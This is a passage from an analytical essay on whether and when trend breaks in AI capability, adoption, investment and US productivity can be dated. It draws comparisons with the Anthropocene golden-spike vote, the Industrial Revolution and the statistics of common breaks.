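| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Growth can accelerate only if machines can replace labour | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Output should outgrow its inputs | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Rising capital share of income | Capital should do more of the work | Positive: up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
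| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Cheap information capital should pile up | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital | The fastest-improving capital should displace the rest | Positive, although the share of computers had fallen |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology | Unrecorded improvements in computing should show up in the industries that use it | Negative: no broad increase |

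Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He extended the two positive trends and found that capital's share would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would need more than a century. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign, but one of those four was ambiguous in the 2017 results.

Extending an old trend assumes that it won't break, so it can't show whether a break is coming, but it does provide a baseline for later data. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves about 47% for capital. If capital's share rose at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year and reached 80% in 2100, it would be about 45% in 2026. The current share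 is therefore only slightly ahead of his extrapolation, and the two measures may not match exactly. The record low alone is not evidence of a break, because a series with a downward trend keeps setting record lows.

The rise in capital's share may come from a few companies rather than from machines replacing workers across the economy. According to *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a few companies make most of the world's investment in leading AI models, and their profits and spending can dominate the national figures.

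### How the Transformation Tracker works

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* builds on three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it would fall if each unit of capital produced far more, which might eventually happen. It added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and two measures of how much of a product's price pays for capital throughout its supply chain.

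The lab then rates each of its 12 indicators in five steps.

1. It puts the indicator on a scale where a rise points towards transformation, using logits for shares.
2. It fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows errors to persist, so that a good quarter tends to follow a good quarter.
3. It uses the fitted model to generate an artificial history and fits the model again to that history. Repeating this many times carries the uncertainty about the line into the next step.
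4. From each refitted model, it simulates values after 2019. These vary around the line's level in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with one-year averages of the simulations. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence. A value from the 80th percentile up to the 95th is mild evidence, and anything higher is strong. The rest is neutral.

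The allowance for persistent errors in step 2 has the form

uₜ = φ₁uₜ₋₁ + … + φₚuₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

where u is the distance from the line and ε is a new shock. With one lag and φ at 0.8, a shock of 1 still adds 0.8 in the next period and 0.64 in the one after.

| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
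| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy consumption; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Contradictory | None |

An earlier edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* had seven neutral ratings, three mild and two strong. Only real interest rates have changed category since, though the lab describes them in the same words in both editions.

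### What six out of twelve means

By chance alone, each indicator has a 20% probability of a mild or strong rating, so 12 indicators should produce 2.4 such ratings on average. If the indicators were independent, six or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

But several indicators measure related things. Two concern software, two concern energy, and output growth directly affects productivity growth. If the 12 indicators were six pairs that always moved together, chance would produce six or more mild or strong ratings about 10% of the time. The fitted models also estimate normal variation from the years before the pandemic. Inflation and changes in government borrowing since then could push an indicator outside that range even if AI had no effect.

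Holding the trend flat from 2010 matters more for dating a break. Suppose the simulated averages for an indicator have a standard deviation of 8 units.

| Invented indicator | 2010 | 2019 | 2026 | Position among simulations | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 a year throughout | 0 | 9 | 16 | 98th percentile | Strong |
| Falls by 1 a year to 2019, then rises by 1 a year | 0 | −9 | −2 | 40th percentile | Neutral |

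The indicator without a break is rated strong, while the one with a clear slope change is rated neutral. The lab chose this design so that persistent trends count as evidence and a falling indicator has to recover before it counts. That is reasonable for judging how far an economy has moved towards dependence on capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, too, capital's share rises gradually for decades before growth explodes.

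The design isn't suited to testing whether a trend has changed. In its own notes, the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. Four of the other ten indicators are mild, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if all ten were independent. Output and both productivity measures are neutral.

### The latest output and productivity figures

American growth looked faster after the tracker's July edition. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (Santos, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. But growth varies a lot between quarters. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. Even if growth stayed at 4.3%, output would take more than 16 years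 to double.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualised growth in output per hour at 3.6% in the same quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%. The bureau published this on 5 November, before the upward revision to GDP, so its next estimate will probably be higher.

The table shows how much such figures can change. It combines a March release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics with other estimates reported in CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, Quartz (2026) and The Tribune.

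| Quarter | Earlier estimate of productivity growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First, 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The average revision, ignoring direction, is about 0.6 percentage points, so a one-point rise in productivity growth could appear or disappear when the data are revised.

Productivity growth looks steadier over longer periods. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is almost the same as the average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, and both are above the 1.5% average of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. After nearly seven years of faster growth, output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate.

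This may be a real change in slope, but the data don't show that it began in 2019. The bureau compares whole business cycles, so its comparison splits where the latest cycle starts. Bontadini and colleagues cite their related work on an acceleration after 2017, which attributes about half of the increase in labour productivity growth to making and using software. Both dates are well before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI could have helped sustain the faster growth but can't have started it.

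### Has AI already raised productivity?

The best-known argument that output has left its old trend comes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Revised data had shown far fewer new jobs than first reported while output stayed strong, and he concluded that earlier investment in AI was starting to raise productivity.

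Official estimates for 2025 were lower, first 2.2% and then 2.1%, and were also below the 3.0% reported for 2024. These later figures still support faster growth than in the 2010s, but they weaken the case that the trend changed in 2025.

A shortage of new workers could explain some of the strength in productivity. Output grew quickly in the third quarter of 2025, but the economy added only 584,000 jobs that year, compared with 2.0 million in 2024. Mutikani, reporting for Reuters, cites economists who think trade and immigration policies reduced both demand for workers and their supply. The Productivity Institute also attributes the 2025 gains to strong output with little growth in hours, when AI adoption was still limited. Firms can meet extra demand for a few quarters by asking more of their existing staff, but the resulting productivity gains tend to fade once hiring resumes.

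These explanations don't exclude AI, since some firms may have hired less because they were investing in it. But if AI were the main cause, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that can use it most. Soto and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve, compared industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries, but all three groups had kept fairly steady trends. They would regard a widening gap as early evidence of an effect from AI, but they caution that exposed industries may follow different trends for other reasons.

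Experiments do find that AI tools make people faster at particular tasks. If a task takes a quarter of someone's workday, doing it 10% faster saves at most 2.5% of their time, even without bottlenecks like those that held back software releases.

### Investment and imports

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively, because a new data centre counts as investment when it is built. The increase is smaller than total capital spending, because GDP covers only domestic production. If an American company buys $100 million of imported servers, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change.

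Soto and colleagues added up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then subtracted an estimate for imports. The total was substantial but varied considerably, because imports offset much of the investment in quarters when they rose sharply. Imports were important again in the third quarter of 2026, when equipment investment grew at an annualised 21.8% and net exports took 3.2 percentage points off GDP growth, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese report on the American data.

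Investment also adds to growth only while it is increasing. If AI investment equals 2% of GDP and rises by half in a year, it directly contributes up to one percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at the new level, it adds nothing to growth the following year. An investment boom can therefore produce a few years of fast growth and leave the old trend unchanged, apart from whatever the new equipment contributes.

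### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity may also fall before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to redesign their work, retrain staff and develop new procedures. This is an investment, but national accounts record much of it as an ordinary cost. At first, workers seem to produce less because statisticians don't count this investment as output. Later, output rises with no recorded investment to explain it, so productivity seems to grow faster than it really does.

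In the invented example below, an economy starts with an output of 100, and its labour and recorded capital never change. Unmeasured investment reduces recorded output in the year it occurs, then raises output in every later year by 30% of its cost.

| Year | Unmeasured investment | Recorded output | Recorded growth | Output including the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | | 100.0 |
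| 1 | 2 | 98.0 | −2.0% | 100.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 96.6 | −1.4% | 100.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.8 | 1.2% | 101.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 101.0 | 3.3% | 103.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 103.6 | 2.6% | 103.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 103.6 | 0.0% | 103.6 |

The investment starts in year 1, but recorded output doesn't pick up until year 3. Growth is fastest in year 4, partly because people are returning from reorganisation to ordinary work, and has stopped by year 6. An analyst in year 5 could easily mistake this one-off gain of 3.6% for a slope change that began two years after the technology arrived.

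The theory can explain why useful technology leaves little trace in the statistics for years, but disappointing technology would leave little trace too. Evidence of the hidden investment would help to tell the two cases apart. In a preliminary draft, Bontadini and colleagues find a pattern consistent with firms having invested too little in reorganisation so far. If they are right, much of the initial fall may still be to come. Brynjolfsson's argument implies almost the opposite, that the recovery had begun by 2025.

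### An AI sector growing 27-fold a year

Korinek and McKelvey measure AI's output directly by treating the industry as a separate economy that imports electricity and labour from the human one. For 2025 they count $110 billion of model development, which they treat as investment, and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $23 billion for power and labour gives an "AI GDP" of about $251 billion, which is close to the revenue of the American airline industry and under 1% of US GDP.

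In dollars, this sector grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025. Adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,600% (27-fold) each year. The gap comes mostly from falling prices. For a given level of benchmark performance, the price of a token (a fragment of a word) falls by about 97% a year. But the number of tokens models use per answer grows about 2.2-fold each year, so the price of an answer falls by about 94% a year.

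Growth this fast doesn't establish a trend break, because the two yearly rates are nearly the same. The calculation also couldn't easily have shown a break, because it applies the same rate of price decline to both years. If spending grows steadily, quality-adjusted output does too.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if the quality improvements passed fully into final output, they would add 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound. A model that answers the same test questions at a sixteenth of the price doesn't make its users sixteen times as productive. They also don't claim that the national accounts currently miss enough AI output to change the headline figures materially.

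They expect the problem to grow if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. Customers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models, and the price might stop falling. AI output that had been almost invisible in GDP could appear suddenly. That break in the economic data would reflect a change in how people value AI, and capability might show no break at that date.

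The composition effect that speeds up total AI revenue applies to GDP too. A sector that makes up 0.8% of GDP and grows by 145% a year adds about 1.2 percentage points to nominal GDP growth the next year and nearly 3 points the year after, if it doesn't displace other spending.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates depend partly on what people expect, so they could move years before output does. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and borrowers have to offer them more. A standard formula is

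r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

A ten-year interest rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the decade. If investors who had expected 3% throughout came to expect 3% for eight years and 11% for the last two, the ten-year rate would rise at once from 3% to 4.6%. The date of that rise would mark the change in their expectations, eight years before the change in growth.

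The Stanford lab rates the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence and describes it as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. Government borrowing, tighter monetary policy or the AI construction boom could have raised it. The boom could do this even if the new data centres later prove unprofitable, because companies compete for savings to finance them.

Economists disagree about whether accelerating growth would raise or lower real interest rates. Nordhaus wrote that they would fall to zero, whereas the lab expects them to rise. Nordhaus's view is hard to reconcile with his model, in which each unit of capital produces more and more output. The lab's reasoning is more convincing, but a moderately high rate could have several causes, so it is still weak evidence of accelerating growth.

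### When did young workers start losing ground?

The labour market may show an earlier sign. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to track employment among workers aged 22 to 25. Since late 2022, it had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, even after the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms.

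A break in late 2022 seems too early for AI use to explain most of it, since fewer than 5% of American firms reported using AI even at the beginning of 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, and job advertisements for programmers had started falling earlier that year. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

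The date also depends on whether an analyst looks at hiring or employment, because a level shift in hiring causes a slow decline in employment. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs. If an industry hires 100 people a year at age 22 and each stays in the age group for four years, it employs 400 people in that group. If hiring then drops to 80 a year, employment falls by 5% in the first year and takes four years to fall by 20%.

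If rising interest rates reduced hiring in spring 2022, employment would have been only slightly lower when ChatGPT appeared and would have kept falling for years afterwards. If AI reduced hiring from 2023, the decline would have become easy to see in 2024. Both could have happened, in which case employment totals would show one long fall. Monthly hiring figures by age and occupation would be a better basis than these totals for dating a break.

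## Do the breaks coincide, and can one marker date a take-off?

The estimated breaks in AI capability, adoption and revenue fall between early 2024 and early 2026, but American output has no clear break in those years. A single transition might have affected these series at different times, or several separate changes might have happened close together. Earth scientists had a similar problem, with much longer records, when they tried to determine when humans became the dominant influence on the planet.

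### Twenty-four curves

In 2004, a group of Earth scientists published 24 graphs running from 1750 to 2000. Twelve tracked human activity, such as population, GDP and fertiliser use, and twelve the planet, such as greenhouse gases and the loss of tropical forest. The scientists expected the curves to rise from the start of the Industrial Revolution. Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues (2015), in *The trajectory of the Anthropocene*, extended the graphs to 2010 and recalled their surprise at the dramatic change from about 1950, which they call the Great Acceleration.

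Some curves did not accelerate around 1950. Telecommunications took off around 1990, with the mobile phone, and the spread of farmland and cities slowed around 1950. Steffen and colleagues acknowledge that not all the planetary graphs show a sharp acceleration in mid-century.

Some of the agreement also comes from gaps in the data and the way they are plotted. At least six of the 24 series, including tourism, telephones and sea fishing, have no figures from before 1948, so they can't show a bend around 1950. The graphs also use linear axes, which make steady exponential growth look like a sudden take-off. A series that grew by 5% a year until 2010 would seem to take off in about 1949. Population growth did speed up, however. The population took roughly a century to double to 2.5 billion in 1950 and only 37 years to double again.

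Steffen and colleagues wanted the Great Acceleration to mark the start of the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch defined by human influence. Others had suggested the beginnings of farming, or the late 18th century and James Watt's steam engine. Steffen and colleagues replied that there is clear evidence only after about 1950 that human activity had pushed the planet outside its normal range for the Holocene, the epoch that began 11,700 years ago.

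### The vote on Crawford Lake

Geologists mark the start of an epoch in rock or sediment. *Anthropocene dust up what it means* (2024) explains that they reduce many signals to the clearest one, then choose a site, called a "golden spike", that records it especially well. The Anthropocene Working Group chose the bed of Crawford Lake in Canada. According to ABC 17 News' *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth’s history rejected, scientists say*, the sediment there contains plutonium from nuclear bomb tests, dated to 1950.

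In early 2024, a subcommission of geologists who specialise in the most recent period of Earth's history voted on the proposal, which needed 60% support. IBB-CSIC (2024), a botanical institute in Barcelona, reports that 4 of the 18 members voted for it, 12 against and 2 abstained.

The main scientific objection was that people had been transforming the land for thousands of years, starting at different times in different places. A boundary at 1950 would put nearly all of that history in the previous epoch. Some geologists preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, a looser term that doesn't require a single starting date. Others thought it was too early to declare an epoch, because the proposed one had lasted one human lifetime and left 10 to 15 centimetres of mud in the lake.

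Supporters answered that altering the land is different from altering how the whole planet works, and that the evidence for planet-wide shifts before 1950 is weak. They also disputed the vote. In a press statement reproduced by Clifford (2024), the subcommission's chair and a vice-chair responded to the news reports by calling the vote "alleged". The working group complained of procedural irregularities and missing scientific counter-arguments, according to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) approved the rejection on 20 March 2024. IUGS (2024) cited the voters' wide expertise and said it expected people to keep using the word "Anthropocene" informally.

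### What a marker has to do

A good marker has to be sharp, widespread and simultaneous, but it doesn't have to cause the change it dates. Plutonium appealed to the working group because bomb tests spread it around the world within a few years and almost none had existed before, although it did not cause the growth in population or fertiliser use. Other materials might also work, and Eos mentions plastics as a candidate.

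A marker doesn't have to match the change exactly. Steffen and colleagues proposed the first atomic bomb test, on 16 July 1945, as a marker. That is about five years before the date at Crawford Lake, a gap of about 2% of the 260-year record.

The main objections to the Anthropocene would apply even if plutonium were a perfect marker. A sharp marker can precisely date a boundary that people already agree exists, but it doesn't show that the change itself was sharp. Likewise, AI product launches have exact dates, but changes in the trends around them usually don't.

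### An Industrial Revolution with several starting dates

The Industrial Revolution was once the standard example of an abrupt economic take-off, dated to around 1800 or a little earlier. In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth in that period, because older indexes had given too much weight to cotton and a few other industries that had grown very quickly.

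Suppose one industry grows by 8% a year and the rest of the economy by 1%. If the industry makes up 15% of the economy, total growth is about 2.1%. If it makes up 3%, total growth is about 1.2%. The industry takes off in both cases, but this barely shows in total growth when its share is small.

Slower growth during the Industrial Revolution also implies more growth before it. If output was 100 in 1830, fifty years of 2% annual growth would put it at 37 in 1780, while 1% growth would put it at 61. Historians therefore had to look for an earlier start to growth.

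Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for it in English wages and population. When land is limited, more workers usually means lower wages, because each has less land to work with. Their simplest model expresses this as

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, a is the logarithm of productivity and φ is a constant. The parameter α measures how much wages fall when the workforce grows. If α is 0.5 and the workforce doubles, wages should fall by 29%. If wages stay the same instead, productivity must have risen by 41%.

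Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α using the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell again. By 1630, wages and population were both almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which would have been impossible if productivity had grown much in between. After that, they began to rise together.

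The full model allows the growth rate of productivity to change twice. Bouscasse and colleagues set the date of one change at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution. For the other, they calculated a probability for every decade from 1550 to 1800 and found that 1600 was by far the most likely. The growth rates depend on how much of the economy the model includes.

| Model | Growth per decade, 1250–1590 | 1600–1800 | 1810–1860 |
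|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital and population growth | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also allowing land to become less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the model in the last row. Steam engines ran on coal, so producing energy no longer required large areas of land for firewood and animal feed. The model treats this as a change in the structure of the economy and so attributes less growth to productivity. Its 95% intervals for productivity growth are 1% to 4% a decade after 1600 and 3% to 8% after 1810. These overlap, so even the second acceleration in productivity is uncertain in this model.

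The estimated rate of productivity growth has changed between versions of *When Did Growth Begin?*, but the start date of 1600 has not. An early abstract, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2021), gave 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, while another draft gave 3% until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The 1600 start is almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament. Its reforms may have helped later growth, but on this evidence they can't have started it.

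Coal use and wages give later dates than productivity. Figures for England and Wales that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce imply that energy from coal grew by about 1.0% a year from 1700 to 1750, 2.2% from 1750 to 1800 and 2.9% from 1800 to 1850. Real wages stagnated in the late 18th century and rose sharply only after 1800. Someone could therefore date the Industrial Revolution to 1600 by productivity, 1750 by coal or 1800 by wages. Watt's engine would be a convenient marker for the use of steam, but it came almost two centuries after productivity began to grow.

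### Testing whether series break together

When several series break at the same time, statisticians can date the break more precisely by analysing them together. Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998), in *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, showed that the confidence interval for the date narrows as more series share the break. Random errors in the estimated date can offset one another across series, while a real common break moves all the estimates towards the same date.

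Even so, the interval can remain wide. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001) report in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth* that Bai and colleagues estimated a common break in postwar American consumption, investment and output in the first quarter of 1969. The 90% interval ran from the second quarter of 1966 to the last quarter of 1971, ending before the 1973 oil shock that many people had blamed for the slowdown in growth. Estima replicated the European part of the study in *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998* and found that a programming error had shifted the published dates by one period.

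The method assumes that the series break at the same time. Suppose one series breaks in April and another the following January, and each date is estimated with a margin of three months. Treating them as two estimates of one date gives mid-August with a margin of about two months, an interval that is narrower than either original and contains neither true date.

Oka and Perron (2017), in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, therefore test the assumption itself. They fit the series twice, once with a shared break date and once with separate dates, and measure how much worse the shared date fits. If the errors in different series are unrelated, the comparison is

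LR = T × Σ ln(RSS with shared date / RSS with own date)

T is the number of readings in each series, and RSS is the sum of squared errors, as before. The invented nine-point series used earlier to illustrate break dating fits best with a break at year 4.5. A second nine-point series might fit best with a break at year 6, and the best shared date might be year 5.5. Moving the first series' break to year 5.5 raises its squared error from 1.81 to 2.14. If the second series' error rises from 2.00 to 2.20, LR is about 2.4. That is below 3.84, the usual threshold for rejecting a shared date at the 5% level, so the test can't distinguish the two breaks even though their best dates are a year and a half apart.

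Failing to reject a common break does not prove that one exists, because short, noisy series will often pass the test even when their breaks fall on different dates. Kim, Oka and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, also found that the standard thresholds can reject a common break far too often when successive errors are similar, and recommended simulated thresholds.

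Kim and colleagues applied their version of the test to global temperature and radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors. After removing the effects of two natural climate cycles from the temperatures, they found that both series began rising faster around 1960, and the test didn't reject a common date. They argue that a shared break, together with the physics, strongly suggests that forcing caused the warming. A shared break is stronger evidence of a link than two upward trends, which can easily match by coincidence.

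A shared break is weaker evidence for AI, because capability indices share models and tasks. An outside shock can also make two series break together without either causing the other. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) gives the example of an oil price shock that affects output in many countries. A new chatbot could similarly prompt companies to buy chips, software subscriptions and advertising in the same quarter.

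### An index or a committee?

A composite index averages several series instead of choosing one. The Conference Board, for example, adjusts the components of its indexes so that the most volatile ones don't dominate. But averaging can hide the order of events. Suppose annual growth in three equally weighted series rises from 10% to 20%, in year 2 for the first, year 3 for the second and year 4 for the third. The index grows by 10% in year 1, then by 13.3%, 16.7% and 20%. It shows a smooth acceleration instead of three abrupt breaks, and a search for a single break would probably pick a date in the middle.

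In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) instead uses its judgement to date recessions. It compares employment, income, spending, production and other series, then chooses the month when the economy peaked. It looks for a decline that is deep, widespread and lasting, but has no fixed formula for weighing these criteria. The committee counted the decline from February to April 2020 as a recession, even though it lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread.

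A similar committee for AI could handle problems that a formula can't. It could ignore the jump in American adoption in November 2025, which came from a new survey question, and give less weight to a company's private index. However, outsiders couldn't reproduce its decision, and many of the best-informed candidates work for AI companies. The NBER's committee has also refined its judgement over many recessions, while an AI committee would be closer to the geologists' subcommission, voting on something that has happened at most once.

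### The AI dates side by side

The last column of the table gives a rough expectation of when each series should respond to a rise in AI capability.

| Family | Series | Date of change | Uncertainty | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | ECI record | April 2024 for a bend, September 2024 for a jump | March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend | Immediate |
| Capability | METR's time horizon | April or October 2024 | January 2023 to May 2024 in the analysis that favours April | Immediate |
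| Capability | Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | Slope ratio of 1.5 to 2.8, with no matching bend in public scores | Immediate, and before public release |
| Capability | Design of AI experiments (*TasteVal*) | December 2025 | 48% of resampled datasets give this date | Immediate |
| Computing power | Training compute of the largest models | Faster from about 2010, slower from about 2018 | October 2016 to August 2019 for the slowdown | Up to two years earlier |
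| Computing power | AI chip sales | Slower after 2023 | Short record before the change | Up to two years earlier |
| Adoption | American firms using AI | August 2024 or early 2025 | Several months, partly because of a new sample | Months later |
| Software | Public activity on GitHub | Early 2025 | Smoothing hides the exact month | Weeks to months later |
| Revenue | Leading AI companies combined | 2025, then early 2026 | Unaudited figures and a changing mix of companies | Weeks to months later |
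| Labour market | Young workers in exposed occupations | Late 2022 | Rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring | Months to years later |
| Economy | American output per hour | No clear break since ChatGPT | Large revisions | Years later |

Several dates fall within about six months of September 2024, but this is limited evidence that the breaks coincide. Most AI series are short, and a break search needs data on both sides of a break, so it can only find dates towards the middle of a series. Poleg's search of the old Census adoption series, for example, could only find dates from about February 2024 to May 2025. A date picked at random from that period would fall within six months of September 2024 about three-quarters of the time.

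### The case for one marker

People often need one date even when a change was gradual. Historians end the Middle Ages in 1453, 1492 or 1517 without believing that European life changed in a single year. A shared date lets researchers divide their data at the same point and compare results. It also prevents each analyst from choosing the breakpoint that gives the most striking slope ratio.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 comes closest to the plutonium at Crawford Lake. It has an exact date, people around the world began using ChatGPT within weeks, and it left a trace in the vocabulary of many kinds of text. Chip orders also surged afterwards. The release would be a good marker for the start of mass use.

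ChatGPT's release is a poor marker for faster progress in AI capability. The estimated bend in the ECI came 16 months later, and the jump in September 2024 came more than 21 months later. Those gaps are between a quarter and two-fifths of the ECI's record, compared with 2% for the gap between the bomb test and the Great Acceleration. Capability also grew unusually slowly for about a year after GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months after ChatGPT.

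**The first reasoning models, September 2024.** The ECI record jumped with OpenAI's o1-mini, and other leading developers released reasoning models within about half a year. This marker has a sharp date, applies fairly widely across developers and falls close to the change in capability. Models without reasoning had begun improving faster before then, but the date can still serve as a marker because a marker needn't be the cause of the change.

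September is the best of the three candidates for dating the capability speed-up of 2024. But analysts should treat it as a label, not as evidence that every series broke that month.

**October 2025** is the only candidate directly connected to AI speeding up its own development, through METR's findings at Anthropic. It is too narrow to serve as a marker because it comes from one company's index. Comparable records from OpenAI and Google could change that.

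None of these dates can mark an economic take-off, because there is no clear economic break. If output accelerates in the 2030s, historians might still date the period from ChatGPT or o1-mini, as Watt's engine became a symbol of the Industrial Revolution, but they could choose that date only after seeing what followed.

### The case for an ordered sequence

The alternative is to expect the breaks at different dates, in a particular order. Soto and colleagues describe the usual pattern for general-purpose technologies, which affect most of the economy, as electricity did. The technology gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change only later. In July 2026, they judged the evidence consistent with a build-out phase, with rapid progress in capability and investment but no broad change in the labour market.

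Much of the table fits a sequence. Capability sped up during 2024, adoption by firms between August 2024 and early 2025, coding activity in early 2025 and combined revenue during 2025. Productivity hasn't clearly responded, which is what we'd expect from the J-curve and earlier technologies. A sequence, unlike a single marker, also explains why financial markets have reacted strongly to AI news while output has hardly moved, because share prices can respond to expected profits years before anyone earns them.

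Other rows fit the order badly. Chip sales surged in 2023, before the capability break, because companies were buying computing power for models they had yet to build. Investment thus came before the improvement in capability as well as after it. Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in late 2022, when almost no firms used AI. Either that decline began for other reasons, or the order is wrong for the labour market.

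The order of the early breaks is also less certain than a list of dates suggests. The data are consistent with adoption breaking in August 2024 and capability in September, but also with capability breaking in April 2024 and adoption nine months later, in January 2025.

A more serious weakness is that a sequence with no stated lags fits almost any result. A speed-up in productivity in 2028 could be explained as a four-year lag behind capability, and the absence of one by then as a longer lag.

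The remedy is to state the lags in advance. Kim and colleagues' method can test whether two breaks are a fixed time apart as well as whether they coincide, so a predicted lag can be tested once both series have broken. Someone who thinks productivity follows capability by three to five years would expect the 2024 acceleration to show up in productivity figures between 2027 and 2029. If capability accelerated again in late 2025, they would expect a second response between late 2028 and late 2030. Those periods overlap, so even a clear rise in productivity in 2029 wouldn't show which of the earlier breaks had produced it.

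## How soon could a take-off be recognised?

Analysts can recognise a trend break only once they have enough readings to make chance an unlikely explanation. This delay, or recognition lag, is short when the change is large compared with the usual scatter in the readings. Under favourable assumptions, analysts could recognise a doubling in the pace of AI capability gains within about six months. Economists needed around five years to accept the last two large changes in American productivity growth.

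### A doubling in the pace of capability

Suppose capability grows by 15 points a year, close to the recent pace of the ECI, and then growth doubles to 30 points a year. A new model comes out every two months, starting on the day of the change, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This standard deviation is an assumption, but it roughly matches the measurement error implied by Epoch AI's interval for o1-mini.

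The analyst already knows the old slope from years of data and fits a new line, with its own starting level, to the models released since the change. The standard error of the new slope is

SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here σ is the scatter, tᵢ is the release date of model i in years, and t̄ is the average of those dates. After six months there are four releases, at 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of a year. Their squared distances from the average date add up to 0.139, so the standard error is 1.5 / √0.139, or about 4.0 points a year. The slope has risen by 15 points a year, which is about 3.7 standard errors.

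| Months since the change | Releases | Standard error, points a year | Rise from 15 to 30, in standard errors | Rise from 15 to 22.5, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

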